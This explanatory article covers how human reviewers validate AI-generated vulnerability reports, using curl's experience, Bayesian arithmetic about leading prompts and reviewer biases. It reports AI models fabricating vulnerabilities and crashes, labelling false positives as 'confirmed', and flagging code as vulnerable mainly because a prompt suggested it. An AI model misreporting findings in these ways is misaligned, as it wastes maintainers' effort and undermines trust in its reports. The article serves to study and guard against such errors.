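# How human reviewers validate AI-generated vulnerability reports without relying on their own expectations

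## What a vulnerability report claims and who checks it

A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do what the software's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or running code on another person's computer. Many bugs, such as a calendar showing the wrong weekday, are not vulnerabilities because they don't let anyone do anything forbidden. In a vulnerability report, someone warns the people responsible for a program that it contains a vulnerability, and usually explains how to trigger it.

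AI models now produce much of the content of vulnerability reports, faster than people can check it. A finding is a model's claim that a particular piece of software contains a particular vulnerability, and validating the finding means checking whether the claim is true. A reviewer who already thinks a program is badly written may accept a finding for that reason alone, in which case the verdict adds no evidence that the vulnerability exists.

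### The people who handle a report

*CVD in a Nutshell*, a guide from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that helps coordinate the handling of software flaws, describes the main roles. The finder identifies the vulnerability, and the reporter notifies the vendor, who created or maintains the product. Deployers install the fix, and a coordinator may help the others work together. One party can hold several roles. With AI, the finder is often a model, and the reporter is the person or company that ran it.

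In open-source software, the vendor is usually a handful of maintainers who receive reports and ship fixes. Someone first has to triage each report, which means deciding whether the finding is real, how serious it is and what to do with it. In small projects, the maintainers do this themselves. Anthropic (2026) has engaged six outside security firms to triage what its models find in open-source code. The firms reproduce each issue, judge whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report that goes to the maintainer.

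The experience of curl, a free tool and library for moving data over the internet with many billions of installations, is unusually well documented. Under its disclosure policy, a member of the security team acknowledges each report, and the team investigates and then either accepts the claim or explains why it rejects it. curl rates a vulnerability's severity, or how much harm it could do, as low, medium, high or critical. Low and medium flaws go to a public issue tracker where anyone can join in, while high and critical flaws stay private until a release with a fix is ready. Once the team has dealt with a report, it publishes the report, whether valid or not.

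A confirmed vulnerability normally gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each authority works within a defined scope, which for a software supplier is often its own products. The curl project is one of these authorities, and the team that judges a report about curl also issues the number, so a CVE number on a curl flaw doesn't mean that anyone outside the team has confirmed it.

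### Six claims in one report

Take an invented photo library that reads captions out of image files. Each file stores the length of its caption in two bytes, followed by the caption itself. The library does this:

```
length  = read_two_bytes(file)
caption = reserve(64)
copy(file, caption, length)
```

The library sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption and then copies however many bytes the file specifies, without checking that the number is 64 or less. If the length in the file is 200, the library writes 136 bytes past the end of the space, overwriting whatever the program keeps there. A model finds this flaw and drafts a report with three claims: the caption code lacks a length check, an attacker who emails someone a doctored photo can take over the program that opens it, and the severity is critical. The report comes with a proof of concept, an input or script meant to show the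 flaw happening, which in this case is a photo with a 200-byte caption.

That short report contains six separate claims.

1. The code is as described. The caption function exists, it copies the number of bytes given in the file, and no line in it compares that number with 64. A reviewer can settle this by reading the right version of the source.

2. The behaviour occurs. When the library opens the photo, it really does write outside the 64 bytes. The code can be just as described and this can still be false, for instance because another function throws out every file with a long caption before the copy runs. The proof of concept bears on this claim. So does an oracle, a mechanical test that says whether the forbidden behaviour occurred, without anyone's opinion. For memory errors a common oracle is a special build of the program that halts at the first write outside the permitted space.

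3. An attacker can reach it. A photo that arrives by email comes from a stranger, who can put any length in it. If the library only ever opens photos that the same program saved earlier, no stranger chooses the number.

4. It breaks a security rule. The rules come from the project's threat model, its statement of which attackers and which kinds of harm it defends against. curl has a long list of things it does not count as vulnerabilities, among them small memory leaks, transfers that never end, most crashes that a malicious server can cause, and trouble that arises only when an application uses the library in an undocumented way. If the caption overflow could do no more than crash the program, a project with similar rules would probably fix it as an ordinary bug.

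5. It is as severe as stated. In curl's scheme a critical flaw is one that a remote attacker can exploit easily, in a common configuration, without the victim having to do anything. By that standard the caption flaw is not critical, because somebody has to open the photo.

6. It is new. Another person may have reported the same flaw last week, or the maintainers may have fixed it in the current version.

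The first four claims build on one another. If the function does not exist, reviewers have nothing further to check, and they cannot assess severity until someone has shown that a rule is broken. Novelty is independent of the other claims, since a duplicate report can be true in every other respect.

The claims also differ in what could settle them. Whether the library writes past byte 64 depends on the program and the machine it runs on, while whether that matters, and how much, depends on whom the project has decided to protect. The same coding mistake can therefore be rated almost anywhere on the severity scale. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes three that closely resemble the caption example: an unlimited copy into a 32-byte space in OpenSC (rated low), a copy without a bounds check in ImageMagick (high), and an unlimited read of text into a fixed space in Asterisk (critical).

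Reviewers can mean different things by "confirmed." The firms that check findings for Anthropic count a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if they later learn that someone had already reported it or that the maintainer will not fix it because it is outside the threat model. A maintainer who closes a report for either reason does not contradict the firm, because the maintainer is judging whether the report is new or in scope.

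### Why checking is the bottleneck

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate findings in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed the great majority of those. Anthropic calls independent human triage "the rate limiting step".

Reviewing has sped up, but the backlog has still grown. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* lists 23,019 candidates as of 22 May 2026, of which 1,900 had been reviewed. Over the next five months or so, the firms reviewed roughly 4,500 more, well over twice their earlier total, while the number of unreviewed candidates rose from about 21,100 to about 31,600. Part of that growth reflects a wider count, because the May figures cover only Claude Mythos Preview and the November figures include other Claude models. At the pace of those months,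 the firms would need around three years to clear the existing backlog. Anthropic has also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the independent check, some of them at the maintainers' request. It warns that these may include false positives, which the maintainers have to identify themselves.

Reviewing AI-generated findings can cost far more than producing them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides by curl's lead developer, quotes an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, the review came to $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including the cost of fixes.

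Reviewers' workload can grow even when a smaller share of reports is false. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) cites figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported issue did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42 percent to 24 percent. At 10,000 reports a month, 24 percent is 2,400 reports, which would take at least 2,400 hours to rule out. With 1,000 reports a month and a rate of 42 percent, the same work would take at least 420 hours.

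Some organisations now filter AI findings before a maintainer sees them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

### How the reports to curl changed

For years curl paid a bug bounty, a reward for each valid vulnerability report, to encourage people to spend the long hours it then took to find a flaw. Generative AI let people produce reports without spending those hours. Stenberg recalls confident, overly polite submissions about programming interfaces that did not exist and buffer overflows that could not happen; in one, everything was made up, including the crash. In 2025, fewer than one in twenty reports to curl identified a real vulnerability. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and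 left HackerOne, the commercial platform that had handled its reports.

The curl project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April post on Stenberg's blog, put the volume of reports at about double that of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Almost every report showed signs of AI help. Yet the share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 percent, slightly above its level before the invented reports began. Another 43 percent or so, on average for much of 2026, described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a November post on the same blog. More than half of the reports therefore described a real flaw.

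Curl dropped its bounty at nearly the same time as the models changed, so it is impossible to tell from curl's numbers alone which change improved the reports. The models look like the larger cause, because people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, and not all of those projects had just dropped a bounty. However, this was an informal poll on social media, and other evidence is less encouraging. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI material affected large projects most and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

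Reviewers have no less work now that reports are better. Ellis points out that plausible reports take much more effort to close than obvious junk. Stenberg says assessing an issue takes hours to days, and longer for higher-quality reports, whereas fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Duplicates add to the work because several people run the same tools on the same code. In April, Stenberg guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November the team had confirmed 81.

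Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that vulnerability reports no longer warrant special treatment. He used to teach new team members that they owed every vulnerability report a prompt answer, which they did not owe to ordinary complaints, because reporters offered a rare insight and kept it quiet until a fix was out. Valsorda argues that the insight has lost its value because language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them without outside help. Attackers can run them too, so secrecy protects less than it did. In his view, the scarce work is assessing which findings are real, and a stranger cannot do that for maintainers who have no grounds yet to trust the stranger's judgement. On this view, reports in a security inbox are about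 as likely to describe real flaws as the raw output of a model.

curl allows a rough test of that last point. In early November an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, and the maintainers confirmed five, or 11 percent. That is not far below the 15 or 16 percent of the spring, and the team had meanwhile raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity flaw. One batch for one project proves little, but it fits the claim.

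Valsorda's critics have a reasonable case about how to respond. Ellis, who helped to build the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, regards limits on incoming reports as a stopgap at best. A false alarm takes an hour to check, but a real flaw that a triager dismisses stays in the software, and the next person to find it may not report it. Ellis and Valsorda agree that judgement is in short supply.

### What a reviewer expects

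Almost every reviewer starts checking the caption finding with some idea of how it will turn out. A reviewer's prior is the probability they give to a flaw before seeing the model's report, and it comes mostly from their expectations about this particular code. The photo library's maintainer, for example, may feel sure of the caption function after testing it for years. That confidence can be justified and still mislead. Stenberg describes curl as among the most widely scrutinised source code in the world, yet the team confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in it in under a year.

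Reviewers' expectations about AI-written reports affect how much a report changes their minds. A volunteer who spent 2025 refuting made-up vulnerabilities had correctly learned that fewer than one report in twenty was real, but by April 2026 that estimate was too low by a factor of three. Reviewers who trust the newer reports because they are polished will accept too many of them as vulnerabilities, since in Stenberg's experience these reports are usually right about the code but often wrong about security.

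Reviewers also have expectations about what a real flaw looks like, and most of curl's vulnerabilities don't match them. The classic flaw in a C program like curl is a memory error, much like the caption overflow, but *curl on OSS-Scanner* attributes only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities to mistakes that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented.

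## When agreement with a reviewer's belief is evidence

Suppose the photo library's maintainer has distrusted the caption function for months, because a contributor wrote it in a hurry and nobody has tested it with long captions. Then a model's report describes the very overflow the maintainer suspected. How much more confident the maintainer should become depends on how the report came about. The report may justify much more confidence, but the maintainer's confidence should barely change if the report only repeats a suspicion that the model got from the maintainer.

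### Three things called agreement

"The reviewer agrees with the model" can describe three situations.

When a maintainer expects an overflow and the model reports one, the finding may only match what the maintainer already believed. At this point nobody has checked whether the overflow exists, and the belief and the finding could both be false.

A reviewer's endorsement of a finding after reading the report is only as strong as the checking behind it. A maintainer who opens the source and sees that no line compares the length with 64 has made a new observation. If the maintainer only finds the model's explanation convincing, there is still just one argument for the finding. The weight of the word "confirmed" in a report also depends on what anyone did to confirm the finding. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop* describes a scan of 178,000 lines of curl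 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which flagged five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. People who investigated them found that four were false positives or had no effect on security, and the fifth was a low-severity flaw.

Two parties can also reach the same finding separately. For example, a maintainer records a suspected missing check in a private note in March, and in June a stranger's model, with no access to the note, reports the same missing check in the same function. Such agreement can be evidence for the finding, provided the two parties don't share a source of error, as two runs of one model may.

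Reviewers go wrong when they treat a report that fits their belief as independent confirmation of it. "I suspected it, and then the model found it" sounds like agreement between two independent sources, even when the model found it because the reviewer asked about it.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for counting the report as support has four premises.

1. The reviewer had grounds to suspect a particular flaw, F.
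2. The model reports F.
3. The report did not depend on the suspicion.
4. The model reports F more often when F is present than when it is absent.

Therefore the report raises the probability of F. Each premise is open to an objection.

The reviewer may have poor grounds for suspicion. Untidy code, a contributor the reviewer dislikes, or a recent scandal in some other image library can all produce a suspicion that has little to do with F. A baseless suspicion makes the reviewer's probability too high both before and after reading the report, but the report still moves it in the right direction. The grounds affect only where the reviewer starts, so the report would be equally strong evidence for someone who had never suspected the function.

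The model may have reported something other than F. A vague suspicion, such as "something is wrong with the caption code", fits almost any report about that function. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines nine vulnerable pieces of code that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first called safe, then called vulnerable when the prompt credited the code to a distinguished security engineer. All nine new verdicts were correct, but the model identified the real flaw in only two cases and part of it in two more. In the other five, it was clearly wrong about the flaw. In one of these, the program would crash if a file contained two attributes with the same name, but the model reported a pointer to memory that was no longer valid, a problem the code did not have. A reviewer with only a general suspicion of that code would have counted the report as agreement. To rule this out,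 the reviewer has to state F beforehand in enough detail that a report could miss it, including the function, the missing check and the input.

The premise that fails most easily is that the model's report is independent of the reviewer's suspicion. Independence requires that, among functions that contain F, the model reports F equally often whether or not the reviewer suspects it. The same must hold among functions that don't contain F. A reviewer who types the suspicion into the prompt breaks this condition, but it can also fail without any contact between reviewer and model. If the source code contains the comment "TODO: check length", the comment may have prompted both the maintainer's suspicion and the model's report, which together would then provide little more evidence than the comment alone. Such dependence weakens the report as evidence but doesn't necessarily make it worthless,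 and the size of the loss can be calculated.

The argument depends on the model's hit rate, which is the chance that it reports F if F is there, and its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it reports F if F is not there. Nobody knows these rates exactly, but even rough guesses are useful, because a reviewer often knows whether a given prompt will raise or lower them. The true-positive rate that companies publish is different. It is the share of a model's findings that reviewers confirm, and it depends on how many flaws there were to find, so the same model will score well on neglected code and badly on code that others have already cleaned up.

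### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Writing R for the model's report,

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\text{not } F \mid R)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid \text{not } F)}$$

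The odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. All the numbers below are illustrative.

The maintainer's prior for the caption overflow is 0.2. The model has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 8. A report raises the odds from 0.25 to 2, a probability of about 0.67. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 functions like this one, 20 have the flaw, and the model reports 16 of them. The other 80 are sound, and the model reports 8 of those. The maintainer has one of these 24 reports, and 16 of the 24 are true.

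Now suppose the maintainer ran the model personally and wrote in the prompt, "I think this function overflows on long captions." The hit rate rises to 0.9 because the prompt directs the model to the function, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability after the report is about 0.27. The report's text could be identical in both cases.

| How the report came about | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of F after a report | Probability of F if the model reports nothing |
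|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Prompt names the suspected flaw | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Prompt names the flaw, with a smaller rise in false alarms | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The last column shows that a leading prompt makes a "yes" worthless as evidence but barely weakens a "no". If a model that is inclined to agree finds nothing when directed to the suspected line, the maintainer has learned about as much as if it had found nothing after a neutral prompt. Naming a suspected flaw in a prompt can therefore be sensible, as long as the person who wrote the prompt doesn't treat a positive answer as corroboration.

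After the report arrives, the reviewer can also make the mistake of counting an earlier suspicion as new evidence. Suppose that before noticing anything special about the caption function, the maintainer would have put the odds of such a flaw at 1 to 16, or a little under 6 percent. Hasty writing and missing tests are four times as common in functions with the flaw as in functions without it, so noticing them raises the odds to 1 to 4. This is the prior of 0.2, which therefore already includes the suspicion. The report, from a neutral prompt, then raises the probability to 0.67. If the maintainer treats the suspicion as a second confirmation and multiplies the odds by 4 again, they become 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. This last increase is a mistake because the maintainer has observed nothing new and has counted the hasty writing and missing tests twice.

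A colleague who has never seen the function may count both the maintainer's suspicion and the report. The colleague starts at odds of 1 to 16, multiplies by 4 for the haste and the missing tests and by 8 for the report, and also ends at a probability of 0.67. Each piece of evidence may be counted only once, whoever supplies it. The worst case is a maintainer who puts the suspicion in the prompt and then cites it as separate evidence. The result is 0.6 where the evidence supports 0.27, because the same suspicion has affected the prior, the prompt and the final tally.

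### What a prompt does to the evidence

Some practical evidence supports the idea that a prompt can raise false alarms so much. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running security models on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. It summarizes the models' bias as "Ask a model to find bugs, and it will find them", whether or not the code has any. Findings hedged with words like "possibly" and "in theory" vastly outnumbered the solid ones. Mythos Preview produced fewer hedged findings than other models, though Cloudflare had deliberately tuned its system to report too much rather than too little.

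Yet Cloudflare also found that narrow prompts gave better findings. A model searched without focus when told to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository, but did much better when told to check one specific function for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as a command. Leading prompts can therefore help find flaws, but Cloudflare's differ from the maintainer's in two ways. Its system generates them in bulk, each covering one kind of attack and one area of code, so the choice of function mostly doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion. Its models can also compile and run code to test their guesses, which gives a reviewer more evidence than the model's agreement alone.

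Shahriar and colleagues tested how suggestive wording affects a model that has only the code to examine. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts, changing only the sentences around the code. One pair of prompts included a statement that an automated security analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". With "SAFE", Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged 28 percent of the vulnerable code and 23 percent of the harmless code. With "VULNERABLE", it flagged 69 percent and 68 percent. The share of vulnerable code it flagged more than doubled, but the share of harmless code it flagged rose by an even larger factor, so the likelihood ratio fell from 1.23 to 1.02. A reviewer who initially put the chance of a vulnerability at 20 percent should have raised it to only about 20.4 percent after receiving a report produced under the "VULNERABLE" prompt.

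The same pattern held when the researchers varied the supposed author, the wording of the task and the earlier verdict. Each extra percentage point of hits came with almost exactly one extra point of false alarms. The shift was not always in the expected direction. GPT-5.2 flagged about 9 percentage points less of the vulnerable code when told that an analysis had already marked it vulnerable. But every model produced more reports when asked for violations of secure coding guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them.

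The models in this setting seem to have relied on the added sentence instead of examining the code. A careful human would also look harder at code that an earlier analysis had flagged or a beginner had written, but Shahriar and colleagues argue that looking harder at harmless code should not raise false alarms, as it did here. Reassuring sentences also made models pass the same vulnerable code that they had caught without them. However, the newest of the models dates from early 2026, and all of them judged isolated snippets in a single answer, with at most ten words of explanation and without running anything. Likelihood ratios close to 1 do not describe the tools that found the hundreds of flaws maintainers have since fixed. The prompts also never named a specific flaw. If naming the caption overflow raised hits and false alarms by the same 10 points, the result would be 0.53, as in the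 table's third row, and a false-alarm rate of 0.6 would be an unusually bad case.

A maintainer who has asked a model a leading question can test how much the wording influenced the answer by asking the same question about code where the answer should be no. For a suspected overflow, the maintainer adds the missing length check to a copy of the function and runs the same prompt on the copy. If the model still reports an overflow, its first report is very weak evidence of a bug. One trial proves little, but a dozen give a rough false-alarm rate for that prompt.

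When a stranger sends the report, the maintainer can't see what the model was asked. In *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, published by the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, Barbero proposes that reporters disclose it. An AI-assisted report would include the prompt, the model and its version, the code and other context it was given, the tools it could use, and the number of runs and retries. It would also state whether anyone had verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning. Barbero regards the polished report as secondary, a summary that can leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts.

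The number of runs can matter as much as the prompt. Suppose a reporter runs the neutral prompt, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.1, ten times and submits any run that reports the flaw. If the runs err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A real flaw is almost certain to be reported at least once, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5, no better than with the leading prompt. In practice, runs of the same model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the ratio would fall less.

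Disclosure has limits, because a reporter can leave out the nine runs that reported nothing, and a maintainer who knows the prompt still has to guess how it affects the rates. But the prompt at least lets the maintainer tell whether the model looked for the flaw because someone had already named it.

### Judging a model by whether it agrees

So far the model's rates have been fixed, even if uncertain. But many reviewers have no idea how reliable a given model is, so they judge it by what it reports. They trust it less if it claims something absurd about code they know well, and more if it points to the function they were already worried about. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people do this spontaneously with human sources.

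People tend to find arguments more convincing when they already accept the conclusion. Edwards and Smith (1996) call this the prior belief effect, and Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) deals with the same tendency in scientific judgement. The tendency can be reasonable. Someone with a large body of good evidence should not throw it away because of one new claim, and *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* points out that judging a claim's plausibility by established beliefs can be a rational strategy. For example, a maintainer who has fuzzed a function for years, feeding it millions of malformed files, has good reason to doubt a report that an ordinary file crashes it, and to doubt whatever produced the report. But the same behaviour can also come from a wish to protect the belief.

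The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann turned this intuition into a small mathematical model in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* and in a 2003 book. A source is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. In the simplest version, a reliable source reports a claim F exactly when F is true. An unreliable source is a randomiser that reports F with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not F is true. The listener has one prior for F and another for the source's reliability, and a single report changes both.

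The change in trust is Bayes' rule again. If the source is reliable, the listener should expect a report of F with the same probability as F itself. If the source is a randomiser, the listener should expect one with probability *a*. So

$$\text{odds that the source is reliable, after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(F)}{a}$$

A reviewer's trust in the model rises if they had given F a probability above *a*, and falls if they had given it a lower one. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and two reviewers each start out thinking the model is as likely to be reliable as not. If both reason correctly, the one who gave the flaw a probability of 0.8 will now put the probability that the model is reliable at about 0.62, and the one who gave it 0.02 will put it at about 0.04.

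The value of *a* matters a great deal for AI findings. A tool that reports bugs whether or not the code has any is a randomiser with *a* close to 1. If *a* is 0.9, a report of a flaw that the reviewer thought 80 percent likely slightly lowers trust in the model, because a randomiser was even more likely than a reliable model to produce it. Bovens and Hartmann also show that, under some conditions, a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of the same hypothesis, makes the hypothesis less probable than it was after the first. The effect is most widespread when the listener had little trust in the instrument, when an unreliable instrument would usually give positive reports, and when the tests are weak. Suppose a maintainer wonders whether a whole image parser was written carelessly, and a scanner they trust little reports a missing check in one function,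 then in the next. After the second report, the maintainer may mainly conclude that the scanner flags everything.

Within this model, it is rational to judge a source by what it says. The reasoning becomes circular when the reviewer uses a conclusion as a new premise. A single report raises the reviewer's belief in the flaw from 0.8 to 0.92 and trust in the AI to 0.62. A reviewer who then gives the report more weight because the AI now seems more reliable is counting the same report twice. Putting 0.92 and 0.62 back into the same equations as priors gives a probability of 0.98 for the flaw and 0.75 for the AI's reliability. Another round would raise both again, even if no one had opened the source file.

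The same circular reasoning can build up more slowly over several reports. Suppose a model reports flaws in five separate functions, and the reviewer already thought each flaw 80 percent likely. With *a* at 0.5, each report multiplies the odds that the model is reliable by 1.6, so five reports raise the reviewer's trust in it from 0.5 to 0.91. This is a fair inference if the reviewer's 80 percent reflects real knowledge of the code, since a model guessing at random would seldom agree with an informed reviewer five times in a row. But if the reviewer is simply suspicious of everything that contributor wrote, the model has gained this trust by having the same bias or by reporting a flaw in every function. A tool with *a* at 0.9 would produce the same five reports about 59 percent of the time. The reviewer then cites the model's good record as evidence for the sixth finding.

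This method of learning whom to trust may not achieve much overall. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated agents that received ten yes-or-no reports from one source and had to judge whether a hypothesis was true and how reliable the source was. Some agents adjusted their trust after each report according to how well it fitted their current belief, while another kept its trust fixed at about two-thirds. When they started with an open mind about the hypothesis, the adjusting agents were barely more accurate than the one with fixed trust, and none of them could recognise a source that was systematically wrong. Agents that started out knowing how often such hypotheses were true estimated reliability better, but this improved their accuracy comparatively little. When such hypotheses were almost always true or almost always false, the adjusting agents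 relied on that knowledge so heavily that they virtually ignored the reports. A maintainer who is certain that the code is clean would similarly give a vulnerability report very little weight.

Reviewers can avoid this problem by comparing reports with known outcomes. Merdes and colleagues call this outcome-based estimation, in contrast to estimation from one's expectations, and give the example of pregnancy tests, whose results one can later compare with actual pregnancies. Bovens and Hartmann describe the same idea as calibration. An archaeologist unsure of a new dating technique tries it on objects with dates carved into them. Reviewers can similarly test a vulnerability-finding model on old code with known flaws, mixed with versions where those flaws have been fixed, so long as the model did not learn the answers in training. Trust based on such a record does not depend on what the reviewer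 thinks of the caption function, so the reviewer can use it to judge a report about that function without circular reasoning.

### A finding the reviewer did not believe

The most instructive case is a report that contradicts the reviewer's expectation and turns out to be right. Two maintainers receive the same report of the caption overflow, and each thinks the model that wrote it has an even chance of being reliable. One expected the flaw and gave it a prior probability of 0.8. The other has tested the function for years and gave it 0.02. They then run the doctored photo on the special build used as an oracle for memory errors, and the build halts. Suppose a real overflow would make the build halt that way in 70 percent of attempts, and a fault in the test setup would do so in 0.1 percent. With *a* at 0.5, the Bovens–Hartmann model gives the following results.

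| | Maintainer who expected the flaw | Maintainer who doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the flaw before the report | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| After the report | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| After the build halts | above 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Trust in the model before the report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the report | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| After the build halts | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The two maintainers began very far apart in their beliefs about the flaw and the model, but ended close together on both. The halt was 700 times as likely with a real overflow as without one, which is enough to outweigh almost any reasonable prior. The doubter also learned more about the model. The report alone had nearly destroyed the doubter's trust in it, but the halt raised that trust above its starting level.

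Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result deserves extra weight when the researcher who reports it had not previously supported the theory it favours. A reproduced overflow deserves no extra weight, because the build halts in the same way whether the reviewer expected the flaw or doubted it. The reviewer's prior belief does matter to an outsider who knows only that the reviewer accepted the finding. If a reviewer who expected the flaw would accept 95 percent of true findings of this kind and 40 percent of false ones, their acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If a doubter would accept 70 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones, the ratio is 14. The doubter's acceptance is stronger evidence, but the doubter also rejects 30 percent of real flaws. A maintainer who had closed the caption report at 0.06 without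 opening the photo would have left the overflow in the library and started the model's next report with a trust of 0.04.

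## How expectations distort a review

A maintainer who has tested the caption function for years may close a correct report about it, and one who has always distrusted the function may accept an incorrect report. Either can read the source carefully for half an hour and still keep their original belief, because expectations affect which lines a person reads and when they stop. Several biases can cause this, and they are easy to confuse.

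### Four biases in one review

Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. The distrustful maintainer finds the copy with no length check and confirms the report without checking whether the calling function rejects every file with a long caption. The confident maintainer opens the doctored photo in an ordinary build, sees a normal picture and closes the report, even though a program can write 136 bytes past the end of a buffer without visible trouble. A maintainer who expected the flaw would probably have tried the special build as well.

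Anchoring means shifting one's own judgement towards one seen first. It doesn't require any belief about the code. Suppose a reviewer would have rated the caption overflow "medium" without a suggested rating. The report's rating is "critical", which the reviewer thinks is excessive, so they settle on "high". A colleague's rating could have had the same effect.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit code, borrows a distinction from research on human operators. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss what the machine did not flag. A reviewer who confirms the caption finding without running the photo risks an error of commission. The reviewer makes an error of omission if the library copies the photographer's name in the same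 unsafe way and they never open that function because the scanner didn't flag it.

Prejudice about a report's origin means judging the same content differently because of who or what produced it. A maintainer closes the caption report because it reads like AI output, but would have opened the photo if a well-known researcher had sent the report. Prejudice can also be favourable, as when a reviewer accepts a weak report because its author is famous.

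One person can have several of these biases at once. A maintainer may dismiss AI reports from strangers and still trust the project's own scanner whenever it reports nothing. An experimenter can tell the biases apart by changing one factor and holding the rest constant.

| Bias | What sways the reviewer | What to change to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | An existing belief about the code | Give the same report to reviewers with different expectations of the code |
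| Anchoring | A judgement seen first | Remove the earlier verdict or rating |
| Automation bias | Reliance on a machine's output | Plant a wrong output and count how many reviewers catch it |
| Prejudice about origin | The name or label on the report | Keep the report and change the label |

### Two opposite errors

These biases can lead a reviewer to accept a false finding or dismiss a true one. If 20 of 100 reports describe real flaws, then at the acceptance rates assumed earlier, a reviewer who expects flaws accepts 19 of the 20 true findings but also sends maintainers 32 of the 80 false ones. A reviewer who doubts the reports accepts only 4 false findings but rejects 6 of the true ones, leaving those flaws in the software.

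The errors also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. Programmers often discover a false finding when they try to fix it and can't reproduce the fault. A dismissed flaw goes unnoticed until someone else finds it, so a reviewer who dismisses too many reports can seem accurate for years.

### Reviewers who start from a machine's list

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers see an AI's review before writing their own. They had 29 developers with professional experience review Java or Python programs of up to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers did a third of the 72 reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers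 had written these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatically generated.

The share of issues that each reviewer kept from the ChatGPT reviews averaged 89 percent. Across all the issues combined, reviewers kept about 81 percent, which suggests that those with longer lists threw out a larger share. Neither number proves automation bias, because keeping a valid issue is the right decision, and the researchers planted no false issues for reviewers to catch. The reviewers don't seem to have skipped the checking, since they took 56 minutes on average with a ChatGPT review and 42 without, although the difference was not statistically significant.

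Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's reviews seem to have overlooked problems that ChatGPT missed. They commented on 371 different lines in total, mostly near the ones ChatGPT had flagged, while reviewers who worked alone commented on 484. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average, and the reviewers who received them ended with a median of 50 percent, the same as the unaided reviewers. If they had searched for the remaining problems as well as the unaided reviewers did, they should have reached roughly 70 percent, assuming that the problems ChatGPT missed were no harder to find than the others. Some of the missed problems were not subtle, such as a line in a number-conversion program that used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16.

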